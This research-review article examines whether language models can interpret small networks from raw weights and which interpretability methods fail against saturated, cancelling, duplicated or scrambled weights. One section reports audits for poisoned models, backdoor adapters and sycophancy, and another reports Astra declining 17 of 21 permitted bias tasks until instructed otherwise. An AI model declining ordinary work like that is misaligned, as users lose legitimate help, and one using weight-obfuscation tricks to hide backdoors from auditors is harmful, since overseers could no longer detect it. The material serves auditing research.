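The mistake about whacking is more serious because it concerns the network itself. Astra noticed that the whacking action had the lowest bias and wrongly concluded that the player avoids it. A low bias only means that an action starts with a low score, which inputs from the previous layer can raise whenever a mole is nearby. A reader has to follow the computation beyond the first layer to see this.

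### Inputs without a layout

Kundu made the picture useless by training networks on an Atari console's memory instead of its screen. Each network has 13,586 weights and receives 128 bytes, whose order is unrelated to positions on the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 got no list of candidate games and could answer that a network was untrained.

Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts: 5 of 5 for Pong, 5 of 5 for Freeway, 4 of 5 for Breakout and 0 of 5 for Ms. Pac-Man. Its explanations suggest that it succeeded by finding the bytes with unusually large outgoing weights and recalling what they store. For Breakout, these included bytes 99 and 101, which it recalled as holding the ball's position, and published maps of the console's memory confirm this. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the prominent bytes but couldn't recall a memory map that fitted them.

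Kundu classes finding which bytes a network responds to as weight reading, and naming those bytes as recall. An auditor could still find which bytes an unfamiliar network responds to, but would have to find out separately what they mean.

A good reader should also give the same answer for equivalent sets of weights. When Kundu reordered the hidden units of the four networks, Claude still named the right game in 6 of 8 attempts, but Kundu calls this control close to trivial. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the size of the weights leaving each input, so a reader who looks only at those sizes won't notice a difference.

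Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, used a slightly harder version on two tanh networks with eight hidden units. They reordered the units and flipped the signs of half of them, producing one of about 10 million equivalent networks (2<sup>8</sup> × 8!). Astra found the same relationships with almost the same strengths as before, 2.44 against 2.35 in one network and 1.71 against 1.72 in the other. The networks had only 105 weights each, but this is good evidence that Astra was working out the function and not just recognising a pattern of numbers.

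### When the reader fills in a familiar answer

Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of his small image classifiers, but no tools or class names. Two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs whose ten classes have a standard order, with vehicles at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Claude named the dataset both times, with at least 90% confidence. It based this on a real pattern in the output weights, whose signs separate the vehicles from the animals.

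He then moved the vehicle classes and their weights to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude found the group at its new positions, but it still interpreted the outputs in the standard order and got all nine pairs of classes it discussed wrong. For example, it took the outputs for cars and trucks to be deer and horses.

So Claude had correctly read from the weights which outputs belong together, but it had relied on memory for what they stand for. It had acknowledged this limit when reading an unaltered network, saying that it relied on the standard order of the outputs to tell cat from dog.

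The same thing happened with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described the images as animal photos. It correctly noticed that one feature responds to dark green and favours output 4, but it concluded that output 4 means "frog" when the class was actually trees.

Claude's arithmetic was often better than its interpretations. The batch normalisation layers in these networks store a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. After three steps, 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Claude saw values near 0.73 and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps.

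Kundu saw similar guesses from Claude. It answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked which language three small language models had learned, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters. In 11 of 21 runs on image generators that draw circles, squares or triangles, it said the generator draws handwritten digits. These 11 included every run on circles.

Ahmed's study is exploratory, and he ran most configurations once, including the one with the moved vehicles. He points out that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be infeasible for any reader. His results therefore don't show what Claude could do with a calculator.

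### Reading by hand and reading with a calculator

Liu and Yang tested this by simulating patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and training tanh networks to predict who would die within a month. In some of the simulations, they planted a relationship that no one could infer from medical knowledge, because it involved made-up laboratory values $l_1$ to $l_{10}$, each between 0 and 10. This relationship was either a threshold, where the risk rises once $l_3$ exceeds 6, or an interaction, where the risk rises only if $l_5$ and $l_8$ are both high.

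Astra had to describe each network with a simple formula. It passed if the planted relationship had the right sign in that formula and at least half its true strength in the network. Without tools, the results were:

| Weights | Threshold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Astra also passed all six tests on 353-weight networks with a relationship half as strong. With only three runs in each cell, the pass rates alone would be weak evidence of a decline, but the estimated strengths also became erratic, ranging from 0 to 2.39 times the true value for the interaction in the largest of these networks.

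In the failed attempts, Astra said that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out the network's slope at one typical patient and treated the network as linear. To see why this fails, suppose $f(l_5, l_8)$ is the predicted risk on the scale the network uses. The strength of the interaction is

$$f(8,8) - f(8,2) - f(2,8) + f(2,2)$$

This is about 1.6 for the relationship Liu and Yang planted, but exactly 0 for any linear formula. Astra had calculated the slope correctly, but a slope at a single point could not have revealed the interaction.

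They then gave Astra a calculator that ran code. In one condition the calculator held the network's weights and could run the network, and in the other it could only run the network. Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Its success rate was the same with and without the weights.

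Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered, not access to the weights. This seems right for their task, where the planted relationships affect many patients, so anyone can find them by running the network on a reasonable range of inputs. But their comparison doesn't cover backdoors that respond to one rare input, which are the main reason for wanting to read weights.

The instructions also affected whether Astra attempted a task. Under a one-sentence default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 tasks to find or repair a bias, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. When the researchers told it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. Some failures in other studies may therefore be due to the prompt rather than an inability to read weights.

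Another option is to train a model for this task. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to diagnose properties of small transformers, such as backdoors, from their raw weights. Ordinary code handles the operations that don't involve any weights. According to Ahmed, they report up to 99% accuracy when their models simulate small transformers. But simulating a network on a given input only shows what running it would show, so somebody would still need to choose the right input to find a hidden behaviour this way.

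### Turning a network back into a program

The most complete reading so far is of a network that Astra wrote to play Breakout. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate the network into Python. Both models were given the weights and the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with code, but they were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

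Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both averaged 502.9 points, as did the network.

A program that copied the network's multiplications would also match it perfectly, so a perfect match alone doesn't show understanding. But both models also explained how the network plays, and their explanations agreed with Astra's original design notes. In the first layer, two units represent the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down. The second layer then steers the paddle there, and the network ignores the bricks. In another test, without any information about the game, both models still produced matching programs and worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid.

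This network is unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units. The weights into the second layer have magnitudes in the hundreds, so each unit there is saturated and acts as an on/off switch, which translates directly into an "if" statement.

A network trained on the same game has nearly 25 times as many nonzero weights, and half of them are smaller than about 0.08. Its units can be partly on, so the effect of one unit depends on the exact values of many others. We could still write the network out in Python, but the program would consist mostly of the original numbers, and there may be no short list of rules that describes what the network does.

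Nobody designed the trained network, either, whereas a model reading Astra's network is looking for a plan that certainly exists and that a similar model devised. Lehmann also found signs of deliberate design in the networks that language models made for his puzzle games, which he calls "programs in network form". In those networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two.

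How well a network plays doesn't seem to affect whether it can be decompiled. Claude and Astra also decompiled three other Breakout networks, and the programs matched the networks in every state tested, even though one network scored only 1 point. But language models had written all of these networks, whereas the failures on trained game networks, such as the one for the asteroid game, came from tests in which the reader couldn't run code. The two sets of tests therefore differ in both how the networks were made and whether the reader had code. It would be useful to test whether a reader with Python can decompile an ordinary trained network.

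### Looking for poisoned models

Goworek and colleagues also tried audits in which Astra could read weight files but couldn't run code. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one model in each pair to output gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. They then asked Astra to identify the poisoned model in each pair.

Astra couldn't have read all the weights, so it had to choose which parts to inspect. Kundu measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight for Claude, depending on the format, and at that rate one of these models would take up at least 500 million tokens.

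| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| A malicious adapter, from a pair | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, from a pair | 30 of 64 | 73% |

Each adapter in the malicious and harmless pairs gave a language model a persona. The two harmless ones made it explain things as if to a child or sound depressed, and the two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. The 32 runs reused these four adapters, so they aren't really independent. Astra often relied on which layers contained the largest changes, and with so few adapters, that pattern could easily be a coincidence.

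Even the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. In all ten runs, Astra found a few rare tokens whose embeddings had been trained in one model but not the other, and identified them as the trigger. This difference probably came from the gibberish, which contained tokens from the whole vocabulary. An attack that made the model write ordinary English wouldn't leave this clue. Astra also needed the clean model for comparison, which an auditor often won't have.

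Astra never found the real trigger or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter does. For the model poisoned afterwards, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. An auditor might use such results to decide which model to examine more closely, but couldn't use them to identify what was wrong with it or to clear a model of suspicion.

The results on sycophancy seem to conflict. Astra failed to pick the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all four of its attempts, whereas Claude succeeded in all six runs in Kundu's replication. If both were equally likely to succeed on every attempt, the probability that all four failures would be Astra's is 1 in 210, so the difference probably isn't luck.

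But the two setups used different models as readers, and Kundu trained new pairs of networks, whose sycophancy may have been easier to see. Kundu also provided the vocabulary and the embeddings, which let a reader connect directions in the weights to particular words. Claude could also run code on the weights, so it didn't have to rely on reading the raw numbers. To explain the difference in results, someone would have to test both readers on the same pairs, with and without the vocabulary.

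### Is this a new ability?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the MIT work cool, but thinks it shows that Astra is "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". The experiments on copying heads support this view. In Kundu's version, Claude worked with three language models of about 7 million weights, without their embeddings, and could run code on the weights but couldn't run the models. Although nobody had suggested the method, it multiplied the matrices inside the attention heads, as researchers do, and its list included the true copying head in all 15 runs.

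Goedecke objects in the title of his post that language models "are not superhuman" at reading and writing weights. His heatmaps support this for the game networks, since they let a person see the same layout at a glance. Astra had to extract it from about 17,000 numbers without a calculator, which is remarkable, but the difficulty makes the result little more informative about the network. Goworek and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to be superhuman to be useful, because interpretability involves a lot of repetitive inspection that a model could take over.

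These views are compatible. Honnibal objects to the word "natively", and Liu and Yang's results suggest that his objection is reasonable, since Astra read larger networks reliably only when it could compute. If Nanda is right, needing to compute is not a failing, because human researchers also use computers for this work.

### Would a reader recognise a constant network?

None of these tests asked a language model to identify a network whose weights look complicated but whose output is constant, or nearly so. The outputs vary even in the controls that might sound like such a test. Liu and Yang's networks with nothing planted still predict a patient's risk from age and other characteristics. Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its accuracy fell to 7.78%, which means it didn't always choose the same class, since that would have scored exactly 10%. Claude didn't detect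 the scrambling and still classified the network as one for colour photographs.

Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Claude correctly labelled all of them untrained, which shows that it doesn't assign a function to every set of weights. But untrained weights have a recognisable statistical pattern, and several of Claude's answers cited the limits of the standard range for initial weights. A trained network whose units had saturated or cancelled out wouldn't have that pattern.

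The closest thing to a test of redundancy was partly accidental. To hide which of four control tasks a network had learned, Kundu gave every network eight inputs and four actions, some of them redundant. In the pole-balancing task, the third action duplicated the first and the fourth duplicated the second. Claude noticed in every run on this task that the scores came in matching pairs. But a well-known spacecraft-landing task also has eight inputs and four actions, and Claude interpreted the duplicates as the spacecraft's paired side engines.

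A second version used ten inputs and five actions. Claude named the right task in all seven replies that mentioned padding or unused inputs and in none of the 21 that didn't. So it could work with redundant weights once it recognised them, but it usually didn't consider that some weights might be redundant.

A proper test would use pairs of networks that look alike but behave differently. One could start with a trained game network whose last hidden layer has outputs $h$ and whose scores for the possible moves are $Wh + b$. Next, duplicate every unit in that layer, and give the first copies random outgoing weights $R$, several times larger than those in $W$. The outgoing weights of the second copies then decide what the network does:

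$$Rh + (W - R)h + b = Wh + b \qquad\text{or}\qquad Rh + (-R)h + b = b$$

The network on the left plays exactly as before, while the one on the right makes the same move in every position. Their first layers are identical, so they have the same heatmap. Reordering the units and, if they are tanh units, flipping the signs of some would make the duplicates harder to spot.

A second set of pairs could use saturation. In one network, large biases would keep every unit of a hidden layer on a flat part of its activation function for all possible boards. Its partner would have equally large biases but larger weights, so its units would still switch. A third set could compare a network whose output is constant with one whose output differs for a single rare board.

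For every network, the language model should be asked the same question, which is how the output depends on the input. It should be free to answer that the output is constant, in which case it should also give the value. It would help to repeat the test with no tools, with code that can analyse the weights, and with permission to run the network. Comparing the results with those of a script that merges matching units and computes interval bounds would show whether the language model adds anything, since the script alone should solve most of the first two sets.

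A reader that named the game for both networks in a pair would be describing what the networks were trained on, not what they do. The results on Whac-A-Mole and on the reordered classes suggest that readers without tools would often do this.

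## Which interpretability methods survive misleading weights?

The paired networks described above would also test the methods that human researchers use. Researchers seldom read a list of numbers. They calculate something from the weights, or run the network and change parts of it. Three small networks from earlier sections show where these methods go wrong, because we already know that their outputs are constant:

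- The saturated network has three tanh units whose pre-activations never get closer to 0 than 4. For inputs between 0 and 1, its output stays within 0.001 of 0.
- The cancelling network, $y = 2\tanh(3x+1) + 5\tanh(-3x-1) + 3\tanh(3x+1)$, always outputs 0.
- The zero network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x$, also always outputs 0.

### Weight sizes and singular values

The simplest method is to assume that large weights matter and small ones don't. It fails on all three networks because none of their weights is close to zero.

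A matrix's singular values, or spectrum, are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few of a layer's singular values are much larger than the rest, the layer seems to depend on only a few combinations of its inputs. Reordering the units doesn't change the singular values, but rescaling them does. Suppose two ReLU units have incoming weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both singular values are 1. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the singular values become 10 and 1. The layer now seems to depend mostly on the first input, but the network still computes the same function.

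Multiplying the weights of neighbouring layers seems to work better, but it ignores the activation function between them. For the cancelling network, the product is 2 × 3 + 5 × (−3) + 3 × 3 = 0. The network $3\tanh(x) - \tanh(3x)$ also has a product of 3 − 3 = 0, but its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 1.29 at $x = 1$.

### Products of attention matrices

An attention head's query and key matrices have no activation function between them, so their product is meaningful. That product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, stays the same when someone transforms the queries and keys without changing the attention scores.

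The product can still mislead. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every position's score has no effect. In a model that adds a bias $b_K$ to its keys and doesn't rotate them, the bias adds $(W_Qx)^\top b_K$ to every score, which makes no difference however large it is. The product also doesn't show saturation. To see that the saturated head described earlier puts nearly all its attention on the first position, we would need the range of its scores, which depends on the inputs.

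Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used these products to study a language model with 67 million weights. They first split each matrix into simple parts, using the method described below, then combined each query part with each key part. One layer had 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, giving 720 pairs. One pair had a strong effect at short distances and a weak or negative effect further away, as expected of a mechanism that attends to recent words. The pattern appeared in several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of it.

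This analysis used data as well as the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues needed the usual sign of each part's activation to tell whether a pair raises or lowers a score, and they admit that they "cheat slightly" by taking it from data.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list $\theta$ and splits it into parts that add up to the original:

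$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Ideally, each part does one job, and the network needs only a few parts for any given input. A part can include a small share of the weights of many units, and doesn't have to match a unit or a layer.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, which trains the parts with three penalties:

- Faithfulness penalises any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.
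- Minimality penalises any difference between the network's output and the output from only the $k$ parts that seem most important for that input.
- Simplicity penalises parts that span more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than they need.

This version estimates importance using gradients, which saturation makes unreliable. For example, when the car network's switch $\tanh(1000v)$ receives a velocity of 0.01, multiplying the weight by its gradient suggests that removing the weight would change the output by about 0.00000008. Removing it would actually reduce the output from 1 to 0.

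Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with ablation. They split each matrix into rank-one parts, each of which is a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$. A second network predicts the importance $g$ of each part for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number $m$ between $g$ and 1:

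$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

One penalty discourages changes in the output, and another pushes the importances towards 0. A part can therefore have an importance of 0 only if we can fully or partly remove it, along with any other unimportant parts, without affecting the output.

For the switch, a random $m$ between 0 and 1 changes the output by 0.07 on average, which is far below the worst case of 1 but nearly a million times larger than the gradient's estimate. The 2026 version, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to the language model, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

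By these rules, the method should give the right answer for the saturated network. The 2025 versions leave biases in place, and the biases of 7, −6 and 4 keep the three units saturated even without any of their incoming weights. Those weights would therefore have an importance of 0. Only the outgoing weights would matter, because without them the output would be −0.3.

The cancelling network should also cause no trouble. A single part can hold all three incoming weights, (3, −3, 3). Halving that part gives

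$$2\tanh(1.5x+1) + 5\tanh(-1.5x-1) + 3\tanh(1.5x+1) = 0$$

so the part is unimportant on every input. If each unit had its own part, all three would count as important, but the penalty on importance favours the single part.

The zero network is different because a connection that bypasses its ReLU units cancels their output. Halving the units' incoming weights gives $x/2 - x = -x/2$, so those weights count as important even though the intact network always outputs 0. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately count two parts as important if they can be removed together but not separately. Without that rule, a decomposition could consist of invented parts that work only in one exact combination.

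Redundant layers also look important. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into a toy network. Their method split the matrix into two parts, correctly found no others, and predicted that both parts matter on almost every input. Deleting the layer's weights would block the signal, but we could skip the layer without changing the network's output.

The first two versions also disagreed about a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units. The first version split the network's output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function, while the second found a single mechanism that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the first result was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$, but they had originally been unsure what the right answer was. They did know the right answer for networks that store many features in a few dimensions.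 In those networks, the second version recovered the features' directions almost perfectly and their sizes to within about 3%, whereas the first version underestimated the sizes by about 10%.

### How well does this work on a language model?

The 67-million-weight model has four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split all its weight matrices except the embeddings, and about 10,000 of the resulting parts were in use. On average, 205 of them mattered for any one token. Many of the parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to words like "and" and "or".

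Keeping only the parts with some importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these parts leave out much of what it learned later.

The search for damaging removals found a more serious weakness. These are the differences between the predictions of the original model and those of the reduced one, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical:

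| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would normally score below 11. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts is worse than replacing the model with random guesses.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every such attack. Parts that are inactive on an input still interfere slightly with the network's computation on it, and an extensive search can add up many of these tiny effects. They would like their decomposition to be more robust, but they don't know how robust it needs to be.

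They also still use gradients to trace how the parts affect one another, and they warn that if an attention head's softmax is saturated, gradients will tend to underestimate the effect of whatever feeds into it. A part may therefore be assigned the right importance but appear unconnected to the others. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) proposes another way to split a network, which is to find directions in which changing the weights changes the output. If this method tests only small changes, it will also underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

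### Layers without an activation function

The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied avoid many of these problems. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, $w \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x$. If $a_i$ is the outgoing weight of unit $i$, and there are no biases, the output is

$$y = \sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)(v_i \cdot x) = x^\top Bx, \qquad B = \frac12\sum_i a_i\,(w_iv_i^\top + v_iw_i^\top)$$

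The matrix $B$ completely determines the function, and the function completely determines $B$. Reordering, rescaling, duplicating and cancelling units all disappear in the sum. For example, take three units that compute

$$y = (x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) - x_1\cdot x_1 + x_2 \cdot x_2$$

Their matrices add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

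so the output is always 0. If $B$ isn't zero, we can split it into perpendicular directions $e_k$ with strengths $\lambda_k$, which gives $y = \sum_k \lambda_k (e_k \cdot x)^2$. This lists the directions in the input that raise or lower the output, without running the network on anything.

Stacking layers makes this harder, because each layer can double the degree of the polynomial. After ten layers the degree can be 1,024, and the polynomial can have far too many coefficients to write out. But a polynomial can't be exactly zero nearly everywhere and then spike, as a ReLU network can. If we choose each input at random from the whole numbers between 1 and a million, a polynomial of degree 1,024 that isn't identically zero will output 0 at most about 0.1% of the time.

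This protection is weaker than it sounds. A polynomial can stay very close to zero on most of a domain and rise steeply at the edge. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, multiplying them is the same as "and", so bilinear layers can encode the logic puzzles that made ReLU networks hard to analyse. A language model with bilinear layers would also still have softmax attention. Most existing models don't have bilinear layers, so this method is mainly useful to people willing to train a new model.

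### Removing units and swapping activations

Ablating one unit at a time works for the saturated network if we replace each unit's output with its average. It fails for the cancelling network because removing any one of the three units makes the network's output vary.

Duplicate units, as we saw, cause the opposite mistake. This can happen because the next unit is saturated. Suppose that two units carry the same signal $s$, which is 0 or 1, to a third:

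$$h_1 = h_2 = s, \qquad y = \tanh(10h_1 + 10h_2 - 5)$$

When the signal is on, the pre-activation is 15 and $y$ is almost exactly 1. When it is off, the pre-activation is −5 and $y$ is about −1. Removing one duplicate while the signal is on lowers the pre-activation to 5, but $y$ falls by only about 0.00009 because tanh is nearly flat in that range.

Activation patching is a related test that copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, distinguish two versions. Noising copies an activation from a run that gives the wrong answer into one that gives the right answer, to see whether a unit is necessary. Denoising does the reverse, to see whether it is sufficient. In our example, the tests give these results:

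| Test | Result | Conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on, set $h_1$ to 0 (ablation or noising) | $y$ stays near 1 | $h_1$ does nothing |
| Signal on, set $h_2$ to 0 | $y$ stays near 1 | $h_2$ does nothing |
| Signal on, set both to 0 | $y$ falls to −1 | The signal depends on these units |
| Signal off, set $h_1$ to 1 (denoising) | $y$ rises to 1 | $h_1$ carries the signal alone |
| Signal on, calculate the gradient for $h_1$ | About 0.000000000004 | $h_1$ hardly matters |
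| Compare the units' weights | Identical | The units do the same job |

Either unit is enough on its own and neither is necessary, but no single row of the table shows this. The replacement value also matters. If the signal is on half the time, the average of $h_1$ is 0.5. Replacing $h_1$ with this average has no visible effect when the signal is on, but when it is off, $y$ rises from −1 to 0.

Sorting the units by their incoming weights puts exact duplicates next to each other, so we can remove each group together. This takes much less computation than testing units in pairs. Each layer of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 3,072 hidden units outside the attention heads, which makes about 4.7 million pairs, and a third duplicate would make the pair test fail too. Sorting won't find two units that carry the same signal but calculate it in different ways.

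### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary describes a layer's activations as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. It handles the duplicate units well because they always have the same output. The dictionary can represent them as one feature with direction (1, 1), and removing that feature removes both.

In the cancelling network, the activations are always a multiple of (1, −1, 1), so a dictionary would contain that direction (or that direction and its opposite, since features usually can't be negative). The feature would be very active, and someone looking at examples might decide that it detects whether $x$ is above −⅓. But its effect on the output is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. A dictionary describes what varies inside the network, and we need the outgoing weights to find out whether that variation affects the output.

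Dictionaries also have redundancy problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several failure modes of dictionaries, including dead features, duplicate features and features that change from one training run to the next. Another problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. In an extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example and explain nothing.

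Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with their own parameter decomposition method. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the transcoders' dictionary, but the number of parts in use in the decomposition stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they increased the number available eightfold. It stayed stable because the unused parts have to be removable in any combination. If the method split one mechanism into several overlapping parts, keeping some of the extra ones would distort the output.

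Their method also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objective, except when the test differed from the training.

### A scrambled GPT-2

People who rent computing power sometimes scramble a model's internals so that the owner of the computer can't read their prompts. Florencio and Barton asked whether this also defeats interpretability methods. They compared the standard GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, to a scrambled version they trained themselves. They tested both on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the answer is Mary.

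Although the paper discusses several kinds of scrambling, including linear transformations, the experiment used only one. Each token has a number, and Florencio and Barton shuffled the numbers once, before training. They describe these results:

| Method | Standard model | Scrambled model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much each layer and head favours the right name | Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 help most | No visible difference |
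| Patch all the information at one position | Most of the work is over by layer 8 | Same route, but less sharp, with layers 9–11 still active |
| Patch one attention head | The same two heads help most | Their contribution is less clear, and more heads have a negative effect |

The paper bases these differences on plots averaged over eight prompts and gives no effect sizes. Its abstract says the first method became too noisy, but its results section says the method hardly changed.

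The scrambling probably didn't cause the differences. A new network starts with random embeddings, so the token numbers carry no meaning, and shuffling them before training doesn't change what the network has to learn. The two models were also trained on different texts, and two ordinary models trained separately might differ just as much. If anything, the similarity in the first row is more surprising. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so separately trained models shouldn't rely on heads with the same numbers, and the head patching results suggest that these two don't.

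Florencio and Barton didn't test whether the methods work again when the scrambling is known. But they must have known which outputs stood for "Mary" and "John" to compare the scores for those names. In this experiment, undoing the scrambling means putting the rows of the embedding matrix back in order, which can be done exactly.

A better experiment would transform the weights of a single trained model without changing its function. We can predict some of the results. The logit lens multiplies a vector $x$ from the middle of the model by the final output matrix $W_U$, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. If someone transforms every such vector by an invertible matrix $M$, they have to adjust the output matrix to match, and

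$$(W_UM^{-1})(Mx) = W_Ux$$

The logit lens would therefore give the same result, even for an analyst who doesn't know $M$. Patching whole vectors would also work as before. Methods that interpret individual entries of $x$ would fail until the analyst recovered $M$.

### Standard forms and activation ranges

One remedy for equivalent weights is to put every network into a standard form before studying it. For a ReLU unit, we can scale the incoming weights to a length of 1 and adjust the outgoing weights to match. The unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and bias 1 then becomes 0.24, −0.97 and 0.49, as does the version ten times larger, with 5, −20 and 10. For an attention head, Florencio and Barton describe a method that multiplies the query and key matrices, finds the singular values of the product, and divides each one equally between the two matrices.

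Putting a network in standard form removes meaningless differences, so it is worth doing. It doesn't reveal saturation, because a saturated unit stays saturated in standard form. It is also incomplete for deep ReLU networks, since nobody has a full list of their equivalent forms. Even sorting the units is unstable, because a tiny change to two similar units can swap their places.

Combining weights with activation ranges reveals saturation. But as we saw, adding up the range of each term works for the saturated network and fails for the cancelling one. There, we have to add up the contributions for each input first, then take the range of the totals. The ranges can come from recorded activations or from interval bounds, with the drawbacks described earlier.

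### Trying to break an explanation

An explanation should also survive deliberate attempts to break it. These attempts can change either the network or its input, and the two test different claims. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the input the same and search for harmful ways to remove parts of the network, which tests whether the parts they call unimportant really are unimportant for that input. They don't search for new inputs on which a different part would take over.

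Searching for those inputs is the better test for an auditor who worries about hidden behaviour. If the claim is that $h_1$ detects some word, we could search for texts that contain the word but leave $h_1$ off, or that lack it but turn $h_1$ on. A counterexample refutes the claim, but failing to find one is weak evidence for it, partly because gradients are close to zero where units are saturated and so can't guide the search. Compact proofs avoid this problem, but so far only for very small models.

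### Training networks with few connections

The remaining remedy is to train networks that are easier to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as a "dense web of connections". OpenAI instead trained language models in which the vast majority of weights are exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections.

Rescaling can't hide whether a weight is zero, since ten times zero is still zero. A penalty on the number of connections also discourages redundancy. Two duplicate units with outgoing weights of 2 and 3 need about twice as many connections as one unit with a weight of 5, and a cancelling pair adds connections without changing the output.

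*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on circuits found by removing as much of a model as possible while preserving its ability to do one of several simple tasks. The circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, because removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance.

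Doing both tests is a good way to catch duplicates. In the earlier example, we could keep $h_1$, delete $h_2$ and still get the right output, so $h_1$ would pass as sufficient. But deleting only $h_1$ would also leave the output correct, so we would know that something else can do the same job.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for an explanation of each weight separately. It finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

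The conference abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says that making the weights sparser trades capability for interpretability, although larger models improve the trade-off. In an online post with the same title, one of the researchers calls the models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and thinks it unlikely that anyone will train leading models directly in this way.

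The researchers study an existing model by training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two. The combined model has to predict text well even when some layers come from one model and some from the other. An explanation of the sparse model applies to the original only as far as the bridges are accurate, and they could miss a rare behaviour.

Sparse weights can mislead too. The first toy network in this reference has seven weights, and six of them contribute nothing when the input is between 0 and 1. An analyst still has to check each unit's range, which is practical when there are few connections.

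### Claims about inputs nobody has tried

Studying activations instead of weights isn't necessarily safer, because activations only cover the inputs that somebody ran. Serra and colleagues found that some units that stay on or stay off for every training image change state on other images. The weights can sometimes show what a unit does on inputs nobody has run. For example, if a first-layer ReLU unit has a bias of −5 and its positive weights add up to 4, adding these numbers shows that the unit is off for every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

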